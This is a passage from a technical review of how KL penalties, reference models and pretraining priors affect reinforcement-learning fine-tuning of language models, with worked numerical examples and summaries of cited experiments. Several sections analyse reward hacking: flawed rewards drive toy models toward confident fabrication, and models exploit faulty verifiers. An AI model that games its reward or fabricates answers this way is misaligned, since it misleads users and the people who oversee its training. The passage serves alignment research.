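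Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, correct answer A 30 percent of the time and correct answer B 10 percent of the time. The nearest solution that always passes drops the wrong answer and keeps the ratio of A to B, so it gives A 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent. Its divergence from the initial model is 0.9 nats. A model that always gives B passes just as often, but its divergence is 2.3 nats. Even without a KL penalty, the initial model therefore still determines the choice between equally rewarded answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* predicts a collapse, which is a different end point but also depends on the initial model.

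The result is less reassuring when the reward is wrong. If only fabricated answers pass, as might happen on a question the model can't answer, every solution that always passes is dishonest, including the one nearest the prior. A model that fabricated 1 percent of the time would end up fabricating every time, at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its starting point. Staying as close as possible to a benign prior therefore protects people only where some benign answer earns full reward. Shenfeld and colleagues used accurate rewards and mainly measured lost abilities, so their experiments don't test how a faulty reward affects conduct.

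### Do sparse updates show that the prior survives?

Another kind of evidence is how many weights training changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from a base model to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86 percent of the weights were unchanged.

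The KL penalty had little effect on how many weights changed during training. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 69.8 percent of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it. They attributed the large share of unchanged weights mainly to training on answers close to what the model would already write. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90 percent of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 percent unchanged.

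Much of the sparsity in the weight changes comes from rounding, so it does not show that most of the pretrained model survives untouched. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, and rounding erases small changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the models performed identically and the sparsity vanished.

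Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, worked out why weight updates are sparse in training without a KL penalty. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights received a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 percent kept the same rounded value. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes. With a typical learning rate, one step moves it by about 0.000003, so it needs about 26 steps in the same direction. Much higher learning rates made training unstable. Sparse updates therefore largely reflect small steps, which fits the weak-optimization explanation at least as well as the pretrained-prior one.

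Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, but argue that it does not fully explain it. With a more careful measure, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for fine-tuning. Five training runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, also tended to change the same weights. In one layer block, the overlap between runs was 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give 0.37 to 0.47. The pretrained model thus influences which weights change.

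That influence is different from a pretrained prior over behaviours. Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the weights in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged, and the overlap disappeared, so it must have depended on how the weights were arranged and not on what the model tended to say. The amount of change in the weights is also a poor guide to the change in what a model can do. In the small network that Shenfeld and colleagues studied, several measures of weight change predicted forgetting with R² between 0.34 and 0.58, much less well than KL divergence did.

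### Reasoning models without a penalty

According to the RLHF Book lecture, the makers of GLM-5 dropped the KL penalty to speed up improvement. Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. The lecture also describes TMax, a recipe for training command-line agents. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set the penalty coefficient β to zero.

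The restraints now used in place of the KL penalty address a problem with long tasks that involve many tool calls. The model that generates the attempts can differ from the model being updated, because the two run on different software or because the weights have changed in the meantime. In TMax, instability increased after about ten turns and did not appear in tasks of fewer than five. Newer algorithms discard the gradient for tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two models. This keeps each update reliable without holding the model near its pretrained prior.

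This change in practice does not isolate the effect of the penalty on model behavior. Early RLHF models were trained with a penalty and many reasoning models are trained without one, but the reward changed as well, because reasoning models get much of their training from verifiable rewards. The lecture says that these are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, and that the penalty therefore matters less now.

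The comparison is therefore hard to interpret whichever way it comes out. If a reasoning model behaves well without a penalty, its reward may have had fewer errors to exploit, so we learn little about dropping the penalty in training on human feedback. If it behaves badly, the cause may be that its reward checks only the final answer and ignores how the model got there, rather than that the model moved too far from its prior. Reasoning models also differ from early RLHF models in their base models, tasks and length of training.

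The runs by Gao and colleagues are a better guide to what happens without a penalty under a learned reward, and in those runs gold reward eventually fell. A fair test of the penalty's importance would train the same starting model with each kind of reward, with and without the penalty, and then measure its behavior on questions that neither reward covers. TMax makes this comparison only for verifiable rewards, and the lecture reports how the penalty affected reward and stability, not behavior.

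## What it means to hold optimization fixed when the reference model changes

To apply equally strong optimization to two models with different priors, an experimenter could match at least five things: the KL coefficient, the KL divergence reached, the gain in proxy reward, the training data and number of steps, or the n in best-of-n sampling. Matching one usually leaves some of the others unequal.

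### Two bases compared five ways

In the earlier example, a confident fabrication earned a proxy reward of 2, an honest answer earned 0, and the base model fabricated 1 percent of the time. Suppose a second base model, pretrained on different text, fabricates 10 percent of the time. The table shows how often each model fabricates after each kind of matched optimization.

| What is matched | 1% base | 10% base | KL from own base (nats) |
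|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 10% | 0 and 0 |
| KL coefficient (β = 1) | 7% | 45% | 0.08 and 0.41 |
| KL divergence (0.08 nats) | 7% | 24% | 0.08 and 0.08 |
| Gain in mean proxy reward (0.12) | 7% | 16% | 0.08 and 0.02 |
| Training steps, no penalty | 7% | 99% | 0.08 and 2.2 |
| Best-of-n sampling (n = 4) | 4% | 34% | 0.03 and 0.22 |

The prior matters in every row, but the gap between the two models ranges from 9 to 92 percentage points. The choice of measure also affects whether optimization seems to widen or close the gap. Before training, the second base model's odds of fabricating are 11 times the first's. They are still 11 times as high at a matched KL coefficient, but only about 4 times as high at a matched KL divergence. Two researchers could therefore run the same pair of models and disagree about whether the effect of pretraining persists after optimization.

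### Matching the penalty or the distance

Matching β gives both models the same penalty per nat of KL divergence from their reference models. At the optimum, the reward then adds the same amount to both models' log-odds of fabricating, which is 2 in this example. The models can still differ in how far they move and how much reward they gain. The second model moves five times as far in nats because the same increase in log-odds has more effect on the probability of an answer that was already fairly common.

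Matching β is only meaningful if the rewards are on the same scale, since doubling every reward changes the optimum in the same way as halving β. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) put all their reward models on one scale before comparing them. An experiment that trains a separate reward model for each base model needs the same precaution.

Matching the KL divergence fixes how far each model moves from its own reference, but the penalty coefficient β needed to keep it at that distance can differ. In the example, the second base needs a β of about 2 to stop at 0.08 nats, so the reward has only half as much weight relative to the KL penalty as it does for the first base. The two models also stay close to different priors, and the one that stays within 0.08 nats of a base that fabricates 10 percent of the time has stayed close to the worse prior.

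### Matching the gain in reward

The gain in proxy reward measures how far the optimizer got toward its target, regardless of how far the model moved. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which differ greatly in how much KL divergence they use, looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy reward, though reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak in gold reward.

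In the two-answer example, a model can gain proxy reward only by fabricating more, so matching the gains guarantees that fabrication rises equally and the gap stays at 9 points. In a realistic task, a model can also gain reward by giving better answers, so matching the gains shows whether one base model got more of its reward by exploiting errors in the proxy.

The experimenter should match the gain, not the final score. The second base starts with a mean reward of 0.2, more than the first has after training at β = 1. To match their final scores, the experimenter would have to train the second model to be more honest. A base that starts near the maximum score has little left to gain, so the experimenter can't match some gains.

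### Matching the data and the steps

The easiest approach is to train both base models with the same prompts, reward, algorithm and number of updates. This shows the effect of changing only the base model, but it doesn't ensure that both models are optimized equally strongly.

Razin and colleagues explain that the speed of training depends on how much the reward varies among the answers a model currently gives. If nearly all of them get the same score, the model learns slowly. They proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial variance. In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and several reward models, the initial variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward after one pass through the data. When they changed the language model, the reward model that produced the best results changed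 too.

In the example, the reward variance is 0.04 for the first base model and 0.36 for the second. If training simply follows the gradient of expected reward, the second model's log-odds of fabricating initially change nine times as fast, and the change speeds up as fabrication becomes more common. The second model passes 50 percent fabrication after about a seventh of the steps the first needs to reach 7 percent, and it is at 99 percent by the time the first gets there. Real training on many prompts would not follow this calculation exactly, but it shows how the same number of steps can magnify a modest difference in the prior.

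Even when two reference models train on identical answers, they may not improve equally. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining (a late stage of training on curated text). They trained both for 500 updates on the same stored answers to arithmetic problems, with the same randomly assigned rewards. Over 16 pairs of runs, training on answers written by the earlier checkpoint improved that checkpoint by an average of 0.6 percentage points and the later one by 4.5. Training on answers written by the later checkpoint improved them by 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

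The later checkpoint also started out better at arithmetic, with 13.5 percent accuracy against 2.5 percent. But starting accuracy does not explain everything. Two other OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5 percent, yet their best runs reached 8.5 and 55 percent when Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers. Models that behave alike before training can therefore respond very differently to it. These experiments measured ability, so they don't show that conduct varies as much.

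### The best-of-n formula

Best-of-n sampling involves no training, so its strength depends on a single whole number. Researchers usually convert n into a distance with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. The formula contains nothing about the model or the reward. To see why, replace each answer with its rank u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. If there are no ties, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any model and any reward. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio:

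log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

The average of log u for the best draw is −1/n, which gives the formula.

Drawing the same answer twice also counts as a tie, so the argument requires each answer to be improbable. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which several papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. They showed that if every answer has a different reward and none has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and answers with probabilities of at most one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. But if a model gives just two answers, each half the time, the formula grows without limit as n increases, even though the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language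 Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

The two-answer example has many ties, so at n = 4 the true divergences are 0.03 and 0.22 nats, well below the formula's 0.64. The formula also overstates the divergence with pass-or-fail rewards, where all correct answers tie. With a learned reward model and long written answers, ties are rare and the formula is nearly exact.

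### Why best-of-n is convenient and where it misleads

Without ties, best-of-n sampling with the same n moves two bases by the same KL divergence. The selected answer also outscores a fresh one from the same base equally often, with probability n/(n + 1), or 80 percent for n = 4. The scale of the reward doesn't matter because only the order of the answers counts. There is no learning rate to tune and no training that might not have converged. An experimenter can therefore compare the gold rewards of two bases knowing that selection was equally strong by several measures.

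However, the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as probable as it was in the reference model. If a base model fabricates 1 percent of the time, best-of-4 sampling can raise that to at most 4 percent. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model the last one produced.

Some theory supports treating the two methods as equivalent. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved that best-of-n sampling approaches the optimum of KL-constrained reinforcement learning as answers get longer, provided that n grows exponentially with the permitted divergence. They assumed that the model picks each token independently of earlier ones and that the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends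 the comparison to models whose tokens depend on earlier ones. But both papers compare best-of-n with the optimum, which ordinary training often fails to reach.

A ranking of reward models obtained with best-of-n can fail to hold in training, even when the language model stays the same. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a test of accuracy and then used each to pick the best of 16 answers. The accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. But when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, accuracy was at best a rough guide for the weaker ones, and some of the highest-scoring ones produced poor results.

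### The base decides what can be rewarded

Every measure of optimization depends partly on the base model, because the base model helps determine which answers come up during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by training small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games that the researchers generated. In the games, a familiar tool such as a key usually opens an obstacle, but after it has failed twice, switching to another tool is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch, then trained every model with reinforcement learning, using the same budget and no KL penalty.

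When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions made after two failures, 9 of 10 runs learned it with small groups of attempts per problem. When it appeared in 1 of every 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training instead reduced its probability by a quarter to a half. But with four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at 1 in 232. The best predictor of learning was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch, and about 35 such groups gave even odds.

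If the rare behaviour were an exploit instead of a good strategy, the smaller budget would make the model look safe. A supporter of prior anchoring could say that the exploit was too rare in the base to be found, and a supporter of weak optimization could say that training was too short to find it. Matching the number of successful groups would not tell the two explanations apart, because the better base would have to be trained for longer, until it found the exploit as often, and this would remove one of the main ways a good prior protects a model.

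Evidence from real exploits supports this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, concludes that a model cannot exploit a verifier's error if it is too weak to produce the answer that triggers the error. The review also cites work in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

How much the base model matters also depends on whether the reward gives partial credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. When only the full quotation earned a reward, a model that initially produced it about 3.5 percent of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A model that began at about 0.5 percent never learned it. However, rewarding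 near misses can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before. A model is therefore more likely to learn a rare exploit if answers that resemble it also score well.

What to hold fixed depends on the question. Someone choosing pretraining data for an assistant wants to know the total effect of the change, including any effect on how quickly the model finds exploits, so they should keep the training recipe the same. Someone asking whether the prior still matters under equally strong optimization should match the KL divergence or the reward gained, although this removes part of the prior's effect. Comparing the same runs in each of these ways would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

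### A second prior in the reward model

Changing the base can also change the reward. As Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers often build the reward model from the same fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning starts from, adding a layer that outputs a score. This process would give two bases different reward models even if the human judgements were identical.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that such differences can last. Christian, Thompson and colleagues used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement. The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama differed in the same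 way in the probabilities they gave these words.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two families, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Offsetting the gap seemed to take 100,000 pairs or more, and even then one remained between Qwen and the other two families. These runs started from instruction-tuned models, so earlier post-training may have contributed to the differences. Scores for single words also don't show how an assistant trained on these rewards would behave.

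In the two-answer example, suppose the reward model built on the second base model overrates confidence more than the first reward model does, and scores a fabrication 3 instead of 2. At β = 1, the second model would then fabricate 69 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the first. It would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to the language model's prior, which alone raises the rate only to 45 percent. The altered reward accounts for the rest. Both parts of the increase may come from pretraining, but only the first comes from the prior that the KL penalty preserves.

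Using one reward model for both bases removes this problem but may create another. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that they systematically favoured or penalized the writing styles of particular language models. A shared reward model could score one base's answers higher for reasons unrelated to their quality. Malik and colleagues also found that PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different lineages. However, one of the mismatched pairs, Llama Instruct and Tulu, shared a pretrained base and differed only in later training, so the drop is not clear evidence of a pretrained prior. An experimenter could train each base with both reward models to separate the effect of the base from that of the reward model, but would have to check that the mismatched pairs did not do badly simply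 because they were mismatched.

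## Replacing or removing the reference model in preference optimization

Changing the base model usually changes both the starting weights and the reference model. A narrower experiment keeps the starting weights and replaces or removes only the reference model. This helps show whether the penalty only limits optimization or whether it also matters which model the penalty pulls towards.

The KL penalty can be split because the divergence is the difference between two simpler quantities. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

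KL(trained model, reference model) = cross-entropy(trained model, reference model) − entropy(trained model)

Both quantities are averages over the trained model's own answers. Entropy averages −log π(y), so it is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Cross-entropy averages −log π_ref(y), so it is high when the model gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. The entropy part of the penalty discourages the trained model from concentrating on a few answers. Only the cross-entropy part depends on the reference model, and it pulls the trained model towards answers that the reference model is likely to give.

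### Giving the two parts separate weights

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, weighted the two parts separately. With h as the weight on entropy and c as the weight on cross-entropy, training maximizes

expected reward + h × entropy − c × cross-entropy

The ordinary KL penalty is the case where h and c both equal β. The derivation used for a single β now gives

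log-odds of A over B after training = (c/h) × log-odds of A over B in the reference model + [r(A) − r(B)]/h

An ordinary sweep over β keeps c/h at 1. Changing c alone affects only the prior's term, like changing the exponent α in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. The table applies this to the two base models from the fabrication example, with each model as its own reference.

| h | c | 1% base after training | 10% base after training |
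|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 7% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 43% | 71% |
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | 21% | 48% |

The reward has the same strength in the first four rows, so the differences between them come only from the weight on the prior. When c is zero, the optimum doesn't depend on the reference, so the two models end up the same.

However, most experiments with separate weights have varied h. Slocum and colleagues kept c at 0.1 and raised h from 0.1 to 1.1. Raising h shrinks both terms of the log-odds by the same factor, so it makes the model's choices more even without changing which answers are more likely, much as raising the temperature does. The last row of the table shows an example. Varying h therefore cannot show how much the prior matters relative to the reward.

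They aimed to restore variety. If 80 percent of raters prefer one of two answers and both are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives the popular answer 99.9999 percent of the time. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, a larger h made answers more varied and reduced quality less than raising the sampling temperature did. It also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts, although ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium ones.

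Slocum and colleagues found that the model never wrote mostly nonsense, even with h at eleven times c. A model at the theoretical optimum would write mostly nonsense, because the reference model's log-odds get only an eleventh of their usual weight and nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. Training probably stopped well short of the optimum, and the starting weights kept the text coherent.

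Omura and colleagues instead lowered h slightly, also starting from a Mistral model. Setting h to 95% of c raised the score on a coding test from 28.8 to 30.7, and setting it to 90% of c raised the score on an instruction-following test from 59.6 to 60.9. Slightly less variety than the KL penalty encourages may therefore improve single answers, though these tests measure the model's ability rather than its conduct.

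### The case for dropping the reference

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues for setting c to zero because the KL penalty can pass the unaligned reference model's biases on to the finished model, even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. Stopping training early does not remove this bias, because the target itself is biased. The prior-anchoring explanation describes the same mechanism but assumes that what the prior passes on is mostly good.

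An entropy bonus alone works poorly for language because nonsensical answers far outnumber sensible ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers. If a million of them are sensible and h is 1, the sensible answers need a reward about 94 points higher than the rest to make up half of the optimal model's output. Xiao and colleagues dealt with this by restricting their method to answers that resemble natural language. That restriction brings back part of what a reference model supplies, namely knowledge of what counts as ordinary text.

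They measured success by the KL divergence between the trained model and the preferences that its reward model encodes. Their method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller OPT model. A closer match is an improvement only if the reward model is right, which it isn't in the fabrication example.

### A controlled study of the reference in DPO

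Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied the penalty, removed the reference and replaced it, all with the same training data. They used DPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models that could already follow instructions, mistral-7b (built on Mistral's base model) and tulu-2-7b (built on Llama 2), on 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They evaluated the models with AlpacaEval2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, and a correction offsets GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

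The first experiment was an ordinary sweep, with each initial model as its own reference.

| β | mistral-7b | tulu-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

As the penalty weakened, both models improved and then got worse, a decline that resembles overoptimization. When β was lowered from 0.01 to 0.005, mistral-7b's own answers got worse, even though it more often gave the better answer in a held-out pair the higher probability (70.4 percent of the time, up from 60.5 percent). Liu and colleagues suggest that extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens contributed to the instability. With a weak penalty, the probability of some tokens fell by a factor of about 22,000 on average. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell the most, so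 answers grew longer.

This sweep is compatible with both explanations because it covers one model at a time. It also shows how much a comparison of methods can depend on β. ORPO, which has no reference model, scored 14.7 on the same test. It had looked better than DPO because an earlier DPO model used β = 0.1, but DPO with β = 0.01 beat it.

### Removing the reference

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the reference model from the DPO objective and showed that the new objective is equivalent to maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus, with c = 0. They tuned the weight on the entropy bonus and compared the best run with the best DPO run, both starting from mistral-7b.

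The entropy-only model scored 12.84, against 16.25 for DPO. Its answers averaged about 745 tokens, compared with 359 for DPO and 205 before training. The answers were longer partly because every extra token lowers the probability of a whole answer. A reference model largely cancels this effect, since the same answer is long for both models. Without one, training has to overcome the effect to make long preferred answers more probable than short rejected ones.

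Even so, the entropy-only run achieved about three-fifths of DPO's improvement over the initial model. Both runs began with the same weights, so the entropy-only run lacked only the explicit pull back towards them.

A third objective used a reference that didn't depend on the question: the probability that the initial model gave to the answer as standalone text. This version scored 13.63 and its answers averaged 389 tokens, so a reference without the question was enough to keep answers close to DPO's length. But the score was still lower than DPO's, which suggests that conditioning the reference on the question also helped.

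### An entropy bonus in online training

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. In online training, the model learns from answers it generates, so it can drift towards text that the reward model has never seen. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* compares an entropy bonus with a KL penalty in online training. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, using the same algorithm and learned reward with the bonus as with the penalty. GPT-4o-mini judged the results against the dataset's summaries. The researchers divided the entropy bonus by the length of the answer to stop models from increasing it by writing more.

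A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ worked well with a KL penalty, but every model trained with an entropy bonus at that rate soon overoptimized, whatever the size of the bonus. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilized the smallest and largest models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never improved on its starting point.

The entropy bonus does not explain why some runs were stable. At the lower learning rate, the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with the bonus set to zero. Entropy also tended to fall in the stable runs and rise in the overoptimized ones. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that training discouraged variety, stopped the smallest model from overoptimizing at 10⁻⁶ but did not prevent overoptimization in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

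The researchers attribute the difference to how each term affects a model that has drifted. Suppose the trained model gives a garbled summary a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the reference model gives it 10⁻³⁰. With a coefficient of 1, the KL penalty subtracts 48 points from the summary's reward. An entropy bonus adds 21 points, before the division by length, because the summary is improbable under the trained model too. The KL penalty therefore pushes the model back towards ordinary text, while the entropy bonus can push it further away. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still drifted and overoptimized even when the researchers tightened PPO's limit on the size of each update to 10⁻⁴.

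These results suggest that most of the penalty's stabilizing effect comes from its cross-entropy part. The comparison is not exact, because dividing by length gives the entropy bonus a different weight from the entropy inside a KL penalty. The researchers also ran each setting only once, so the middle-sized model may have been the least stable, an odd result, by chance. The experiment supports the need for a reference model to anchor training, but it did not test how that model itself behaves, and a model can keep summaries coherent without being benign in other respects.

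Liu and colleagues' entropy-only model improved on its starting point, so the contrast with DPO also needs explaining. SimPO, a successful method that learns from fixed pairs without a reference, uses the same entropy-only objective but corrects for length and requires a fixed margin between the better and worse answers. When the researchers trained the smallest Pythia model with DPO, the reference's contribution to each comparison stayed within a narrow range, so a fixed margin could plausibly replace it. On this account, training on fixed answers does much to keep a DPO model close to its starting point, and the reference matters more when the model has more freedom to move away.

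### Replacing the reference with another model

In theory, replacing the reference model changes the prior's term in the log-odds but not the reward's term. The initial model does not appear in the formula. Suppose a model that fabricates 1 percent of the time were trained to the optimum at β = 1, with a base model that fabricates 10 percent of the time as its reference. It would then fabricate 45 percent of the time, the same rate the base model would reach with that training.

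The reference model can also be changed gradually, by penalizing a weighted average of the divergences from several models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum for this objective, in which the prior's log-odds are the weighted average of the references' log-odds. With the two base models weighted equally, the fabrication rate at β = 1 would be 20 percent, compared with 7 and 45 percent when each is used alone.

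Liu and colleagues replaced the reference model with each of two stronger models: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scored 20.55 on the same test, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 34.40. They kept the initial models and the preference data the same.

| Initial model | Reference model | Best score | β at best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | Itself | 16.25 | 0.01 |
| mistral-7b | Mistral Instruct | 20.25 | 1 |
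| mistral-7b | Llama 3 | 15.37 | 0.01 |
| tulu-2-7b | Itself | 10.46 | 0.02 |
| tulu-2-7b | Llama 3 | 11.17 | 1 |
| tulu-2-7b | Mistral Instruct | 7.85 | 1 |

The last pairing did worse than no DPO, and its output degenerated at β = 0.1 and below. If the KL penalty only limited optimization, the choice of reference model should not have mattered so much.

Liu and colleagues propose that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model in training. They suggest that similar architecture or pretraining text makes two models compatible, but they did not measure similarity. Mistral-7b and Mistral Instruct share a base model, and tulu-2-7b comes from an earlier generation of the Llama family than Llama 3. A shared vocabulary does not seem necessary, because Llama 3 and tulu-2-7b split text into tokens differently.

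The evidence for this hypothesis is uneven. Mistral-7b gained 4 points from the related Mistral reference, and tulu-2-7b failed badly with the same reference. But with Llama 3 as the reference, tulu-2-7b scored only 0.7 points above its own best. Mistral-7b's score fell by the same amount between β = 0.1 and 0.05 before rising again, so a difference of that size could be noise. The two references differ in size and ability as well as family. Isolating the effect of compatibility would require comparing related and unrelated references that are equally good.

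### Why the best β moved with the reference

With its own initial weights as the reference, mistral-7b did best at β = 0.01. With Mistral Instruct as the reference, it did best at β = 1, scoring 20.25, just below the reference's own 20.55. Even at β = 10 it scored 18.74. The reward's weight relative to the KL penalty is a thousand times smaller there than at 0.01, so most of that improvement probably came from imitating the better model. A strong KL penalty usually keeps a model close to where it started, but here it moved the model away because the reference was a different model.

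Another experiment by Liu and colleagues helps interpret the shift. They trained the original mistral-7b again, this time using the mistral-7b model that DPO had already improved at β = 0.01 as the reference. The best β was again 1, and the score was 16.75, slightly above the reference's 16.24. In theory, the values of 1/β add up across successive stages, so training a reference at 0.01 and then doing a run at 1 has the same optimum as a single run at about 0.0099. Relative to the original model, the new run was therefore not weakly optimized. A large β can mean either light training or a reference that already includes the effects of heavy training.

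Ordinary RLHF uses the same model as the reference and the starting point, but the swaps changed the reference while keeping the starting weights the same. They show that the reference influences what the model learns as well as limiting how far it moves. But they do not hold optimization strength fixed, because Liu and colleagues chose the best β separately for each reference, and they did not report how far each model moved. The compatibility results, if they hold up, also suggest that a model's starting weights limit which other models it can move towards during training.

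These results provide little evidence about whether a benign prior made RLHF safe. GPT-4 scored the training data and judged the quality of the results, so a model could score well while being dishonest in ways that GPT-4 does not detect. Replacing the reference model with an equally capable one that behaves worse would test the penalty's role in safety more directly. This would leave the pretrained weights unchanged, so measuring the full effect of the pretrained prior requires changing the pretraining.

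## The same reinforcement learning on models pretrained on different mathematics data

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. Nearly every mixture included the same two collections of mathematical documents and code. The researchers added varying amounts of three question-and-answer datasets, whose formats they could recognize in the models' later answers.

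| Dataset | Examples | Format of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function that always has the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary written reasoning |

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning started directly from the base model and used questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A correct answer in any format received a reward of 1, and a wrong answer received 0. Most runs used PPO.

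### One format takes over

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets began by answering in a mixture of formats. Within one pass through the training questions, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format, and most of its gain in accuracy came during that switch. By the end of training, it was more accurate with one attempt per question, but the number of questions it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly, a sign that its answers had become less varied.

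The models switched formats more completely than the reward required. Of all the policies that always earn the reward, the one closest to the pretrained model would have kept the original ratio between correct answers in different formats. In these runs, the formats that the models switched away from almost disappeared.

Reinforcement learning also made the answers more uniform in ways that didn't affect correctness. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first sometimes used single quotation marks and sometimes double around the comment at the top of each function. During reinforcement learning it settled on one kind, although Python treats them the same.

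### Four passes or eight

The most informative comparison is between two 150-million-parameter models that differed only in how many times OpenMathInstruct1 appeared in their pretraining data. The pretraining data for both also included TinyGSM.

The base model pretrained with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 gave 62 percent of its answers in that dataset's format and 28 percent in TinyGSM's. Reinforcement learning nevertheless moved it to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the questions. The base model pretrained with eight passes started with a similar mix, and its TinyGSM-format answers were again more accurate, but reinforcement learning moved it to OpenMathInstruct1's format. It ended up less accurate than the first model, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training.

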